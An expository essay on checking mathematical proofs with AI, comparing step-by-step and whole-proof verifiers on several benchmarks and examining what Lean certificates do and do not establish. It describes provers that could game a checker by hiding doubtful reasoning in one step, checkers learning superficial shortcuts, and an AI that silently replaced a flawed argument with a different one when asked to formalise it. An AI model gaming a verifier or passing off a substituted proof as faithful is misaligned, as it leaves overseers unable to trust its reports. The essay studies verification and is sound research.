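Because of the rule about missing cases, Hard2Verify cannot contain an unsound proof whose steps are all correct. In the false proof that x² ≥ x for every real number, which omits the numbers between 0 and 1, the graders would mark the last line as wrong. In the benchmark, a proof counts as correct exactly when all its steps are correct. This holds because the graders assigned each fault of the whole proof to a step, so it is not evidence that checking steps is enough.

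Counting steps as wrong because they rely on earlier mistakes puts a step checker at a disadvantage. The graders marked 780 steps as wrong, and the published percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions are flawed, so a flawed solution has about five wrong steps on average. Suppose each flawed solution had only one original mistake, and its other wrong steps inherited that mistake. A perfect step checker, which takes the premises of each step as given, would flag 158 steps and pass the other 622. It would catch every flawed solution but only 20 per cent of the steps marked wrong. The effect is probably smaller, since some solutions contain several original mistakes, but the labels do not separate original mistakes from inherited ones.

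### How well AI checkers did

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 AI checkers. The general-purpose language models among them read the whole solution, already divided into numbered steps, and judged each step. In a separate test, they had to identify the first wrong step. The table gives percentages for five of them.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Flawed solutions rejected | First wrong step named |
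|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 79 | 94 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 | 91 | 53 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95 | 62 | 80 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 44 | 59 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 10 | 16 | 1 |

The weak checkers failed by accepting nearly everything. In one solution, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted a step claiming that two polynomials are identical, although the argument proved only that they agree at a single point. In another, it accepted a proof by cases that skipped a case.

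GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but when asked for the first wrong step, it identified that step correctly in only 99. The two results come from different prompts, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a checker often rejects a flawed proof without finding the error, which a whole-proof score still counts as a success.

Pandit and colleagues also compared two ways of finding the first wrong step: asking for it directly, or asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejection. In both cases the checker saw the entire solution. When the models had to judge every step, GPT-5's average success rate over flawed and correct solutions rose from 71 to 77 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52 to 66 per cent. The researchers think the models looked more closely at each step when they had to give a verdict on it. Results for weaker models were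 mixed, and some did worse on a measure that penalises lopsided performance. The stronger models thus gained from judging each step with the whole proof in view, which does not show that checking steps in isolation helps.

Longer reasoning also improved step checking. On a combined measure of accepting correct steps and catching wrong ones, the small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 60 when it reasoned briefly and 71 when it reasoned at length. A majority vote over as many as 16 brief attempts barely improved on a single one, apparently because the attempts missed many of the same errors.

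### Pseudo-formalisation

Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford University give the checker an intermediate amount of context. In their method, pseudo-formalisation, a language model rewrites a proof as modules and then checks each one separately. A final call to the model, the calibrator, reviews the objections and decides which ones count. The process can run several times in parallel, and an objection from any run marks a step as wrong.

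Besides a dependency graph, the rewritten proof has a scope forest, a diagram showing where each module gets its assumptions. If a section opens with "let S be a vector space", every lemma in that section inherits S without repeating the definition. Each module inherits directly from at most one other, so it cannot pick up conflicting assumptions from two places.

When the model checks a module, its input therefore includes the module, the premises it inherits, and the exact premises and conclusions of any modules it cites, but not how the proof established those conclusions. In the example at the start of this section, the inherited premises would include "x is positive", which would justify passing the line about x² = 4. The exact statements also let the checker reject the Olympiad lemma that used more than an earlier lemma had established.

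#### A theorem about context length

The argument for short checks is that language models do worse on a task as the text they have to read gets longer, an effect researchers call context rot. Barkallah and colleagues prove that module checks can stay short no matter how long the proof is.

Suppose the text of every module is at most L characters long and every chain of inherited assumptions has at most D links. A module can cite at most L others, because each citation takes at least one character, and it inherits premises from at most D. Together with the module itself, the checker needs text from at most L + D + 1 modules, so at most

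L · (L + D + 1)

characters. The number of modules in the proof, n, does not appear. The theorem adds that a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) of one fixed size could carry out all n checks with an amount of text proportional to this bound. A single reading of the whole proof needs an amount that grows with n.

The bound concerns growth and can be very large. With L = 1,000 and D = 2, it is about a million characters, which is longer than most novels. If no module cites more than five others, 8,000 characters, or eight modules' worth of text, is enough. On Hard2Verify, the average amount of text in a module check did not grow with the length of the proof.

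The theorem applies only to proofs already written in short modules with few layers of assumptions. It shows that a network can imitate a given procedure for checking a module, including any mistakes the procedure makes. Some steps are also hard to keep short. For example, the module that combines the n cases of a proof has to cite all n, unless the writer combines them in stages through intermediate lemmas.

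#### Which parts of the method matter

On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with a single call in which the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the whole solution and judged its steps. After eight runs, both approaches had found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28 per cent fewer correct steps per proof. When the task was to judge whole solutions, the modular method caught clearly more of the flawed ones, but its precision (the share of rejected solutions that really are flawed) was not always higher.

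The full method differs from the single call in several ways at once, so they also tested versions with one part removed or changed.

| Version | What the model sees in each check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | One module, its inherited premises and the statements it cites | Best overall |
| No separate module checks | The original steps and the whole rewritten proof, in one call | Worse than the full method, better than an ordinary whole-proof reading |
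| One original step in context | One step to judge, with the whole solution around it | Fewer false alarms, but many more missed errors |
| One original step alone | The step and the problem statement | Worse on both counts than a step in context |
| No calibrator | The same modules as the full method, but every objection counts | Worse than an ordinary whole-proof reading |

The versions that judge one original step at a time are the most relevant to the dispute. The model missed more errors and raised more false alarms when it was given only the step and the problem than when it was given the step inside the whole solution. This held for every number of runs. Part of the gap comes from the labels, because a mistake inherited from an earlier step cannot be detected from the later step alone. But inherited mistakes do not explain the extra false alarms. These fit the x² = 4 example, where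 a good step looks bad without the assumption it depends on.

Checking each step separately still worked poorly when the model could see the whole solution. The model needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many wrong steps as one ordinary reading of the whole proof. The full method makes about as many calls per run as this step check, since solutions averaged 9.3 steps and their rewritten versions averaged 9.9 modules. Its better results therefore don't come from splitting the work into many small calls.

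Rewriting the proof seems to help even when the model doesn't check each module separately. A model that read the rewritten version in one call did better than one that read only the original. This supports the advice to write out every premise, however someone then checks the proof. It is less clear how faithful the rewriting has to be, because performance fell only slightly when the group stopped comparing the rewritten modules with the original.

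The result without the calibrator weakens the case for relying on step checks alone. In the full method, the calibrator can dismiss an objection that the rewriting caused, judge each original step afresh and report errors that the module checks missed. When it could only match objections to the original steps, the method did worse than an ordinary whole-proof reading. The labels may again explain some of this shortfall, since only the calibrator could mark later steps as inheriting a mistake. Even so, the best method in this experiment ends with a review that goes beyond individual modules.

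### Known errors in research papers

The argument for modules is strongest when proofs are long, but competition proofs are short. Barkallah and colleagues therefore collected 100 mathematics papers, posted between 2023 and 2025, whose authors later announced a correction to a particular lemma or theorem. These papers contain 109 known errors and make up the benchmark ArxivMathGradingBench. One author reported that the proof of Lemma 5 in his paper was wrong, that this affected the main result, and that he did not know whether the result was true.

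The modular method found more of the known errors than whole-paper reading and raised fewer objections that didn't match a known error. It kept this advantage on a subset of 35 papers when the group replaced GPT-5.4 mini with a smaller or larger model from the same family. But after eight runs, both approaches still missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors. Somebody had eventually noticed each known error and the author had admitted it, so both approaches could well miss a larger share of the errors that nobody has noticed.

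The scoring is rough. A checker gets credit for naming Lemma 5 even if its objection to the lemma is mistaken, and any real error it finds that the author never announced counts as a false alarm. If the credited objections are correct, the true precision is therefore at least as high as the published figure.

The group's smaller benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, also requires checkers to explain the errors they find. It uses AI solutions from First Proof's second batch and the referees' reports on them. The group left out one system whose solutions had too many errors, and every solution on which the referees disagreed. Of the 16 solutions left, three were correct and 13 contained a total of 24 errors. A checker had to quote the faulty passage and explain the fault, and another model decided whether the explanation matched a referee's.

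| Method, single run | Share of known errors found | Share of objections that matched a known error |
|---|---|---|
| Module by module | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Whole solution | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The group used GPT-5.5 for both methods and told it to search the web for definitions, check that each cited result was used correctly and look for counterexamples. The group also checked separately that the proof was about the assigned problem, which checking individual steps would not establish. With more runs, the modular method's share rose to 0.71, while whole-solution reading hardly improved.

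There were 24 errors in total, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.54 is about three errors. The test also left out solutions on which referees disagreed. These are likely to be the ones where it is hardest to tell an obvious step from a gap, so leaving them out makes the test easier. Checking modules with exact statements did better than reading the whole text, but the figures come from very few proofs.

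### Fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

An earlier experiment kept the original wording of the proofs and found that judging them step by step worked much worse than judging them whole. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, gave gpt-oss-120B 429 competition proofs that experts had scored out of 7. They counted a score of 6 or 7 as correct. In one version, the model read a proof and gave a verdict. In the other, it divided the proof into steps and then judged each one as the researchers highlighted it, and a proof passed only if every step did.

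The published rates imply the following approximate numbers.

| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted, of about 94 | 74 | 34 |
| Flawed proofs accepted, of about 335 | 26 | 4 |
| Accepted proofs that are correct | 74% | 89% |
| Verdicts that are right | 89% | 85% |

Step checks reduced false acceptances from about 26 to four, but they also rejected nearly two-thirds of the correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues attribute these rejections to the requirement that every step pass. The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of a proof, just as the chance of an error does. If a checker wrongly rejects one correct step in ten, a correct proof of ten steps passes with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is close to the observed acceptance rate.

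Whether step checks are worth the additional sound proofs they reject depends on how common sound proofs are. In the earlier example, a model writes 10,000 proofs, of which 1 per cent are sound. At the rates in the table, whole-proof reading accepts 79 sound proofs and about 780 unsound ones, so about 9 per cent of the proofs it accepts are sound. Step checks accept 36 sound proofs and about 120 unsound ones, which raises the share to about 23 per cent. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding bad proofs might prefer step checks, though most accepted proofs would still be unsound. An author who used them to check a finished draft would often have a correct proof rejected.

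Judging steps separately may not have caused the difference. The same paper tested several sets of instructions for whole-proof reading, one of which told the model to call a solution correct only if every step was rigorously justified. With these instructions, 95 per cent of the proofs that the model accepted were correct, but it accepted only 26 per cent of the correct ones. The step-by-step results lie between these figures and those for the milder instructions used in the table. Checking steps separately may therefore have mainly made the model stricter. A fair comparison would adjust both methods until they rejected the same number of correct proofs, then count the flawed proofs that each accepted.

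Mahdavi and colleagues also show that a whole-proof score can easily mislead. In a different collection of AI-written proofs, a crude rule agreed with the human graders 65 per cent of the time, which was better than GPT-4.1. The rule called a proof correct only if the problem did not mention a triangle and the text contained a row of three dashes. It worked because AI models often wrote bad geometry proofs, and because the OpenAI models that wrote more of the good proofs often separated sections with dashes. A benchmark that requires the checker to locate the error is much harder to pass with such a rule.

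Training a checker on the graders' verdicts can teach it similar shortcuts. After such training, a smaller model agreed with experts about proofs more often, but on problems with known answers, the solutions it approved had the right final answers hardly more often than before. The paper suggests that the model got better at recognising a poorly justified style but not much better at the mathematics.

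Reading whole proofs can also fail on hard problems, even with a strong model. The group asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor showing GPT-5 a correct solution fixed this.

### Making the checker write out each step

A checker can also try to expand a step instead of looking for a fault in it. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an AI agent that rewrites every step in more detail and treats failure to expand a step as a warning. The agent lists what each step takes from the proof itself, what the step takes from outside the proof, and which routine facts it uses. Assumptions made for one case can't be used after that case ends.

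The outside results go into a theorem ledger. Each entry gives the exact statement the proof uses, a proof or precise source, and the reason it applies here. A step stays open until the ledger supports every outside result that step needs. The ledger is meant to catch misquoted theorems and unmet side conditions.

The agent calls a step flawed only if it can identify a specific false claim, invalid inference or misapplied theorem, and it then checks that objection again. It may split a step that contains too much, so the prover does not alone decide how finely the proof is divided. It may not replace the written argument with a better one. It accepts a proof when every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

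Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 flawed. A checker got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Right in total, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
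| Codex reads the whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Structured agent with theorem ledger | 8 | 10 | 18 |

All the methods except the one in the top row were built on Codex, an OpenAI agent running on GPT-5.4. Sun describes the structured agent as significantly better than all the alternatives, but its total only matches that of plain sentence-by-sentence reading. The structured agent rejected one more flawed proof and one more valid proof than the simpler method did, but neither difference means much on 21 proofs.

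The agent was built to be cautious and rejects any proof it cannot finish verifying. It accepted none of the flawed proofs, but that result should be judged alongside the three valid proofs it rejected, because a checker that rejected everything would also accept no flawed proofs. All three valid proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One treated a certain group as linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts in that field routinely assume this, but the general definition does not guarantee it. The agent accepted this proof when it was also given a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

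The other two valid proofs that it rejected both solved the same problem. They divided by certain matrix entries that the stated definition allowed to be zero, though specialists assume these entries are positive for this kind of matrix. A strict reader could call the unstated assumption a missing side condition, while a specialist could call it common knowledge. Checking the written steps more carefully cannot settle which reading is right, as with the proof about sin(x)/x, whose soundness depended on an unstated definition of sine.

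The problems had also been public for some time before the test, so the models may have seen discussions of the answers. When First Proof appeared in a run's records, Sun discarded and repeated the run. But Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly with a single instruction to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that it may have learned about these problems in training. In that case, the other scores may also be too high. Otherwise, a single reading of the whole proof did better than every method in the table.

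### How mathematicians read proofs

Researchers in mathematics education have studied the same choice in human readers. In 2008 Keith Weber reported a study in which eight mathematicians read arguments and decided whether they were valid proofs. They checked some inferences by reasoning formally or constructing a proof of their own, argued informally for others, and sometimes tried examples. How they checked a step, and so partly how they judged it, also depended on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the argument. This is reasonable if mathematicians mostly omit details that they could supply and students often omit details that they could not.

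In a study published in 2012, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and beginning undergraduates who were judging purported proofs. The students spent relatively more time on surface features, while the mathematicians moved their attention back and forth between consecutive lines more. Inglis and Alcock took this back-and-forth reading as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line leads to the next. A checker who sees a step without the lines around it could not read this way. The mathematicians also disagreed about whether some short arguments were valid, so even expert labels may be wrong.

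Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians first skim a proof for its main idea and then go back to check the details. Many had claimed that they do. Inglis and Alcock questioned this because the mathematicians in their study spent, on average, about half of their reading time on the first pass through a proof, which is too long for a skim. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos analysed the same data in 2013 and concluded that the mathematicians often did skim first. Inglis and Alcock published a response.

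An average of one half is compatible with both views. If one reader spends 10 minutes of an hour on the first pass and another spends 50, their average is half an hour, although only one of them skimmed. Eye movements show where a reader looked and for how long, but not whether the reader was looking for the main idea or the next inference. The arguments were also short, and a referee with a 50-page paper may have to get an overview before deciding which lemmas to check.

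### When the prover can respond to the checker

In all these experiments, the proofs were written before the checking began, and their writers had no reason to divide them in a way that suited the checker. The results therefore measure how well checkers catch mistakes that nobody was trying to hide. They don't show how well checkers would do against a strategic prover like the one in the toy model.

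The 48 flawed proofs that GPT-5 judged come a little closer. They came from methods that choose among a model's many attempts. In one such method, the model compares its own proofs in a knockout tournament and then grades the survivors. One AI judge has therefore already preferred the winning proofs, and another also accepted seven of the 48. But Mahdavi and colleagues did not have GPT-5 judge a matching set of unselected proofs, so their results don't show whether selection made the errors harder to catch.

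Barkallah and colleagues describe another study, by Xingyu Dang and colleagues, in which an AI solver and an AI grader work in a loop. The grader sometimes missed a basic mistake shared by a family of related attempts, so Dang and colleagues extracted individual lemmas from the proofs and checked them in a fresh context. This supports checking parts of a proof in isolation when the prover and checker interact, but the study did not test a prover that has learned to put its doubtful reasoning into one step.

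Such a test would train one prover to satisfy a whole-proof checker and another to satisfy a step checker, and would let each divide its proofs into steps in any way. Experts would then count the flawed proofs that each checker accepted before and after training. The experiments that rewarded models for their step scores did let the models adapt, but they used problems with known final answers, so nobody had to judge whether a proof was sound.

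Pseudo-formalisation might hold up better than most methods in a test of this kind, because the prover does not choose the modules. On Hard2Verify, the model that rewrote the proofs was not given their original division into steps. It was also instructed not to add justifications that the original lacked, so a line such as "by standard arguments" should reach the checker as an unfilled gap. However, Barkallah and colleagues propose training future models to write their proofs as modules. That would avoid translation errors, but the prover would then choose the steps.

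## What machine-checked proofs show about the limits of step checks

Formalisation is the strictest form of step checking, because a program checks every inference. A prover cannot hide a flaw in a long step in Lean, because Lean rejects any step whose reasoning is missing. Any errors that remain in such a proof are therefore ones that no step check could catch.

### What Lean checks

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To use it to prove B, an author must also supply a proof of A. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks that the function does this and that the author has supplied a proof of A. Other programs, including AI models, may search for the proof, and their mistakes do no harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

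This rules out many of the false proofs in earlier sections. For example, the false argument about tall, narrow rectangles would fail at the step that cites its theorem, because its author could not supply the bounding function the theorem requires. Machine checking handles the five conditions for a sound proof as follows.

| Condition | What the kernel secures | What a reader still has to judge |
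|---|---|---|
| 1. Terms keep one meaning | Each name in the code has one definition | Whether that definition is the paper's |
| 2. Conclusions follow from premises | Every inference in the code | Nothing |
| 3. Premises are available | Every hypothesis has a proof or is an axiom | Whether the axioms are acceptable |
| 4. No step depends on itself | A proof uses only what Lean has already accepted | Nothing |
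| 5. The last line is the theorem | The code proves the Lean statement | Whether that statement is the claimed theorem |

The axioms are easy to check because a single command lists any that a theorem uses beyond the three standard ones in Mathlib, Lean's main library. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* also warns about "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author use a lemma without proving it, and about shortcuts that use a larger program than the kernel for part of the checking.

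Definitions take more thought, because Lean can accept one that doesn't match its meaning in prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give essentially this example: let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). No such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But if n is defined using Lean's sInf function, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty, Lean accepts the definition and sets n to 0. An author could then prove in Lean that n = 0. Under the prose definition, this means that x + y = 0 has no solution, which is false because 0 + 0 = 0.

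The "final" numbers in an earlier section caused a similar problem, but here the default value makes it harder to see. Another Lean function, Nat.find, returns the smallest number with a given property only if the author supplies a proof that one exists, so a translation that used it would fail. The kernel accepts either function, so someone who knows what the paper means has to notice which one the code uses.

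Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, for definitions of this kind, no program can always decide whether the number exists, even with a device that could tell whether any given program ever stops. They conclude that no AI system can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. But the theorem concerns a single method for all such definitions, and there is no reason to think that human readers could decide them all either. An author who proves that the number exists removes the difficulty for that definition, and careful authors do this anyway. The result therefore gives little idea of how hard an ordinary paper is to translate.

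### A correct certificate for a wrong proof

A Lean proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the prose. Suppose a student tries to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1 by factoring it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative when x < 1.

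Bastounis and colleagues report that when a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof that uses the correct roots. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)², which makes the theorem obvious. Lean accepted the proof, which confirms that the theorem is true, but the student's proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such substitutions to the usual way of producing Lean proofs. An AI system drafts code using the prose as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the prose contains an invalid inference, Lean will reject every faithful translation, so any translation it accepts must have changed the argument. The procedure therefore favors unfaithful translations when the prose proof is flawed, which is when a reader most needs a faithful one.

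### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can. The paper's main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can act on a fluid at rest and make its speed grow without limit by time 1, while its energy stays bounded. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Willison that its AI agents needed about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

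OpenAI described its code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that some intermediate results in the paper differ from their closest counterparts in the code.

#### One derivative too many

In the equation Nφ = F, F is a function of two variables with period 1 in each, and N is the derivative in a fixed direction. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the solution φ and its derivatives up to order m by a constant times the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The bounds in the corresponding Lean theorems use derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

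That makes the Lean version weaker. For example, when m = 0, F could be sin(2πky)/k⁴, where y is one of the variables and k is a positive whole number. F and its first four derivatives never exceed about 1,559, however large k is, but the fifth derivative grows in proportion to k. The paper's bound on φ therefore stays fixed as k increases, while the Lean bound grows.

The paper's short argument for its stronger bound splits F into waves of different frequencies. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency r has height at most a constant times (1 + r)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this bound by (1 + r)^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by another factor of 1 + r, which leaves a constant times (1 + r)^−3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. The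 Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums terms of size (1 + r)^−4 instead.

A reader who follows this can see that the paper's bound also holds, provided that solving the equation loses only one power, as stated in an earlier result in the paper. But the reader has to check the prose to learn this, because Lean checked only the weaker bound.

#### A different bound with a different proof

In Lemma 10.5 the argument changes as well. The lemma shows that two solutions of the same problem must be equal. To do so, it needs a limit on an integral that involves w, the difference between the two velocities, near the edge of a ball of radius R. Write B for a measure of the size of w around that ball and A for a measure of how quickly w varies from place to place. The two limits, with a constant C in each, are:

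- Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) · B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) · B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, because 1/R times R^(−3/4) is R^(−7/4). The other terms differ, because only the Lean version contains A. The paper bounds B in terms of A, but removing A from the Lean version would require a bound in the other direction.

The extra quantity, A, comes from a change of method. The paper uses operators called Riesz transforms to express the pressure in terms of the velocity, and it cites a published theorem about them. The Lean proof replaces that theorem with an inequality that involves the derivative of w, which introduces A. If the paper had misquoted its theorem, as Roby once misquoted his own, the Lean proof would still have passed.

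#### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The company has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*.

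OpenAI's explanation is plausible. If it is right, the theorem still holds, but the paper is an ordinary informal proof that still needs a referee. Refereeing it will be hard. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 dense pages. If they believe this mainly because of the Lean certificate, they should be confident in the theorem but not in every lemma in the paper.

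Matching every lemma in the paper with a Lean theorem that states the same thing could lend the paper more support. This would show that the lemmas are true, but the reasons given for them in the prose might still be wrong. To certify the reasons as well, someone would have to compare the prose proofs with the Lean proofs step by step, and each comparison would be an informal judgement of the kind formalisation was supposed to replace.

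Such comparisons take people a long time. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which result to examine. An AI system might make the work much faster, but people would have to trust its reading of both texts.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

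In the Navier–Stokes case, the mismatches are in the middle of the proof. A dispute about another OpenAI result, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, concerns the definitions that the final statement depends on.

Every group has a von Neumann algebra, but different groups can have the same one. Take the four pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11. We can add them without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00, or with carrying and dropping any overflow, so that 01 + 01 = 10. These rules give different groups, but the algebra of both is the functions on four points. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that different groups cannot have the same algebra if they satisfy two conditions. One is ICC, which means that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The other is property (T), which restricts how the group can act on infinite-dimensional spaces.

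To state a counterexample in Lean, an author has to define the algebra, both conditions, and what it means for two groups or two algebras to be the same. A mistake in one definition could make the theorem easy. For example, Connes proved in the 1970s that all countable amenable ICC groups have the same algebra. Property (T) excludes these groups, but if the code defined it too weakly to exclude them, Lean would accept a fifty-year-old result as a counterexample.

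In August 2026 J. L. Nielsen objected to OpenAI's claim over how the code defines its objects. The kernel cannot settle an objection of this kind, because it takes the definitions as given. But specialists can separately ask whether the conjecture is false, and the evidence on that question favours OpenAI.

Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, constructs a different counterexample. He developed it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI announced its own. He describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T) that have the same algebra, and explains why both constructions work. Each combines a group H with a commutative group D on which H acts. The algebra depends on a space of points built from D and on how H moves those points, but not on the rule for adding the points. OpenAI keeps H fixed and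 changes D, much as in the example with carrying, while Zhou keeps both groups and changes how H acts on D. MathWorld, a reference site, also treats OpenAI's groups as valid and as the answer to a related question.

None of this answers Nielsen, because a theorem can be true even if its Lean version has faulty definitions. Zhou's paper also doesn't settle the conjecture. AI systems found most of its construction, and Lean checked only selected parts, although Zhou checked the argument himself and thanks several mathematicians for comments. But if Zhou is right, Connes's conjecture is false regardless of what OpenAI's code defines. Someone who knows both operator algebras and Lean needs to read the code itself.

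### Corrections to the 722 manuscripts

Most of the results that OpenAI released in October had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, catches this sort of mistake. It would also have caught the problem in the two dependent papers, because their Lean proofs would have had to import a proof of the construction they used, and no valid proof existed.

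OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an outdated citation. Formalisation would have forced the author to deal with a missing hypothesis in the code, but the hypothesis could still be missing from the prose.

It is unclear whether any of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, but it seems that none did. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, which summarises an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, OpenAI had formalised 300 main results at the time of release. OpenAI's repository still listed 300 after the withdrawals, so none of the three was among them unless OpenAI had added others in the meantime. A valid Lean proof of the same result would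 also have given OpenAI a reason to repair the informal proof instead of withdrawing the manuscript.

The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or about 2 per cent. That share doesn't measure the error rate, because nobody could have read the whole collection so quickly. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the sign error, while a later Infobae article credits outside experts. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts, all related to number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and just one had a formal verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

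### Can experts read what Lean leaves over?

Defenders of formal proofs reply that little work remains, because an expert has to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. This reply is strongest for Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean proof by Anthropic's model is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but the theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who can read that line can tell what has been proved.

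It also holds up well for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's theorem takes a few lines and uses standard ideas such as derivatives and integrals, and the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues describe are all in intermediate results. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that a public Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is fair for the theorem, once somebody has confirmed that the Lean statement matches it, but wrong for the 166-page argument.

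The theorem's final statement includes an outside force that drives the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. Experts could see the issue because the statement is short enough to read, but Lean cannot check whether the problem with a force is the one mathematicians cared about.

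Connes's conjecture is a harder case, because the final statement depends on several layers of specialised definitions. Checking them is still far less work than checking a whole proof, but fewer people can do it, and they may disagree. Authors can help by using definitions from Mathlib, which many people have read and used, and by proving small test theorems about any new ones. Someone who defines "prime" in Lean, for example, could prove that 2 is prime and 1 is not. Trying to prove that the set is not empty would have exposed the fault in the number defined with sInf.

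The list of things to read can be long. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Because the aim was to translate whole books, every definition and theorem had to match its source, and Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to compare them. The kernel had accepted all the declarations, but Lean users who looked at the results soon objected. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and said that he could not find one without a fatal error. The experts' speed supports the defenders, since statements are quick to read. But a few readers sampling a few books cannot check all 45,000 declarations.

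Anyone who builds on a formalised paper faces the same problem on a smaller scale. An author who needs the four-derivative bound in Lemma 8.6 cannot rely on OpenAI's code, which proves only the five-derivative version. Citing the exact Lean theorem is safer, because a reader can then look up what Lean accepted and compare it with what the new proof needs. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) does this for some of OpenAI's other results, naming individual theorems and the files that contain them. It also cites Comparator, a tool that checks whether a Lean file proves exactly the statements in a trusted list without extra axioms.
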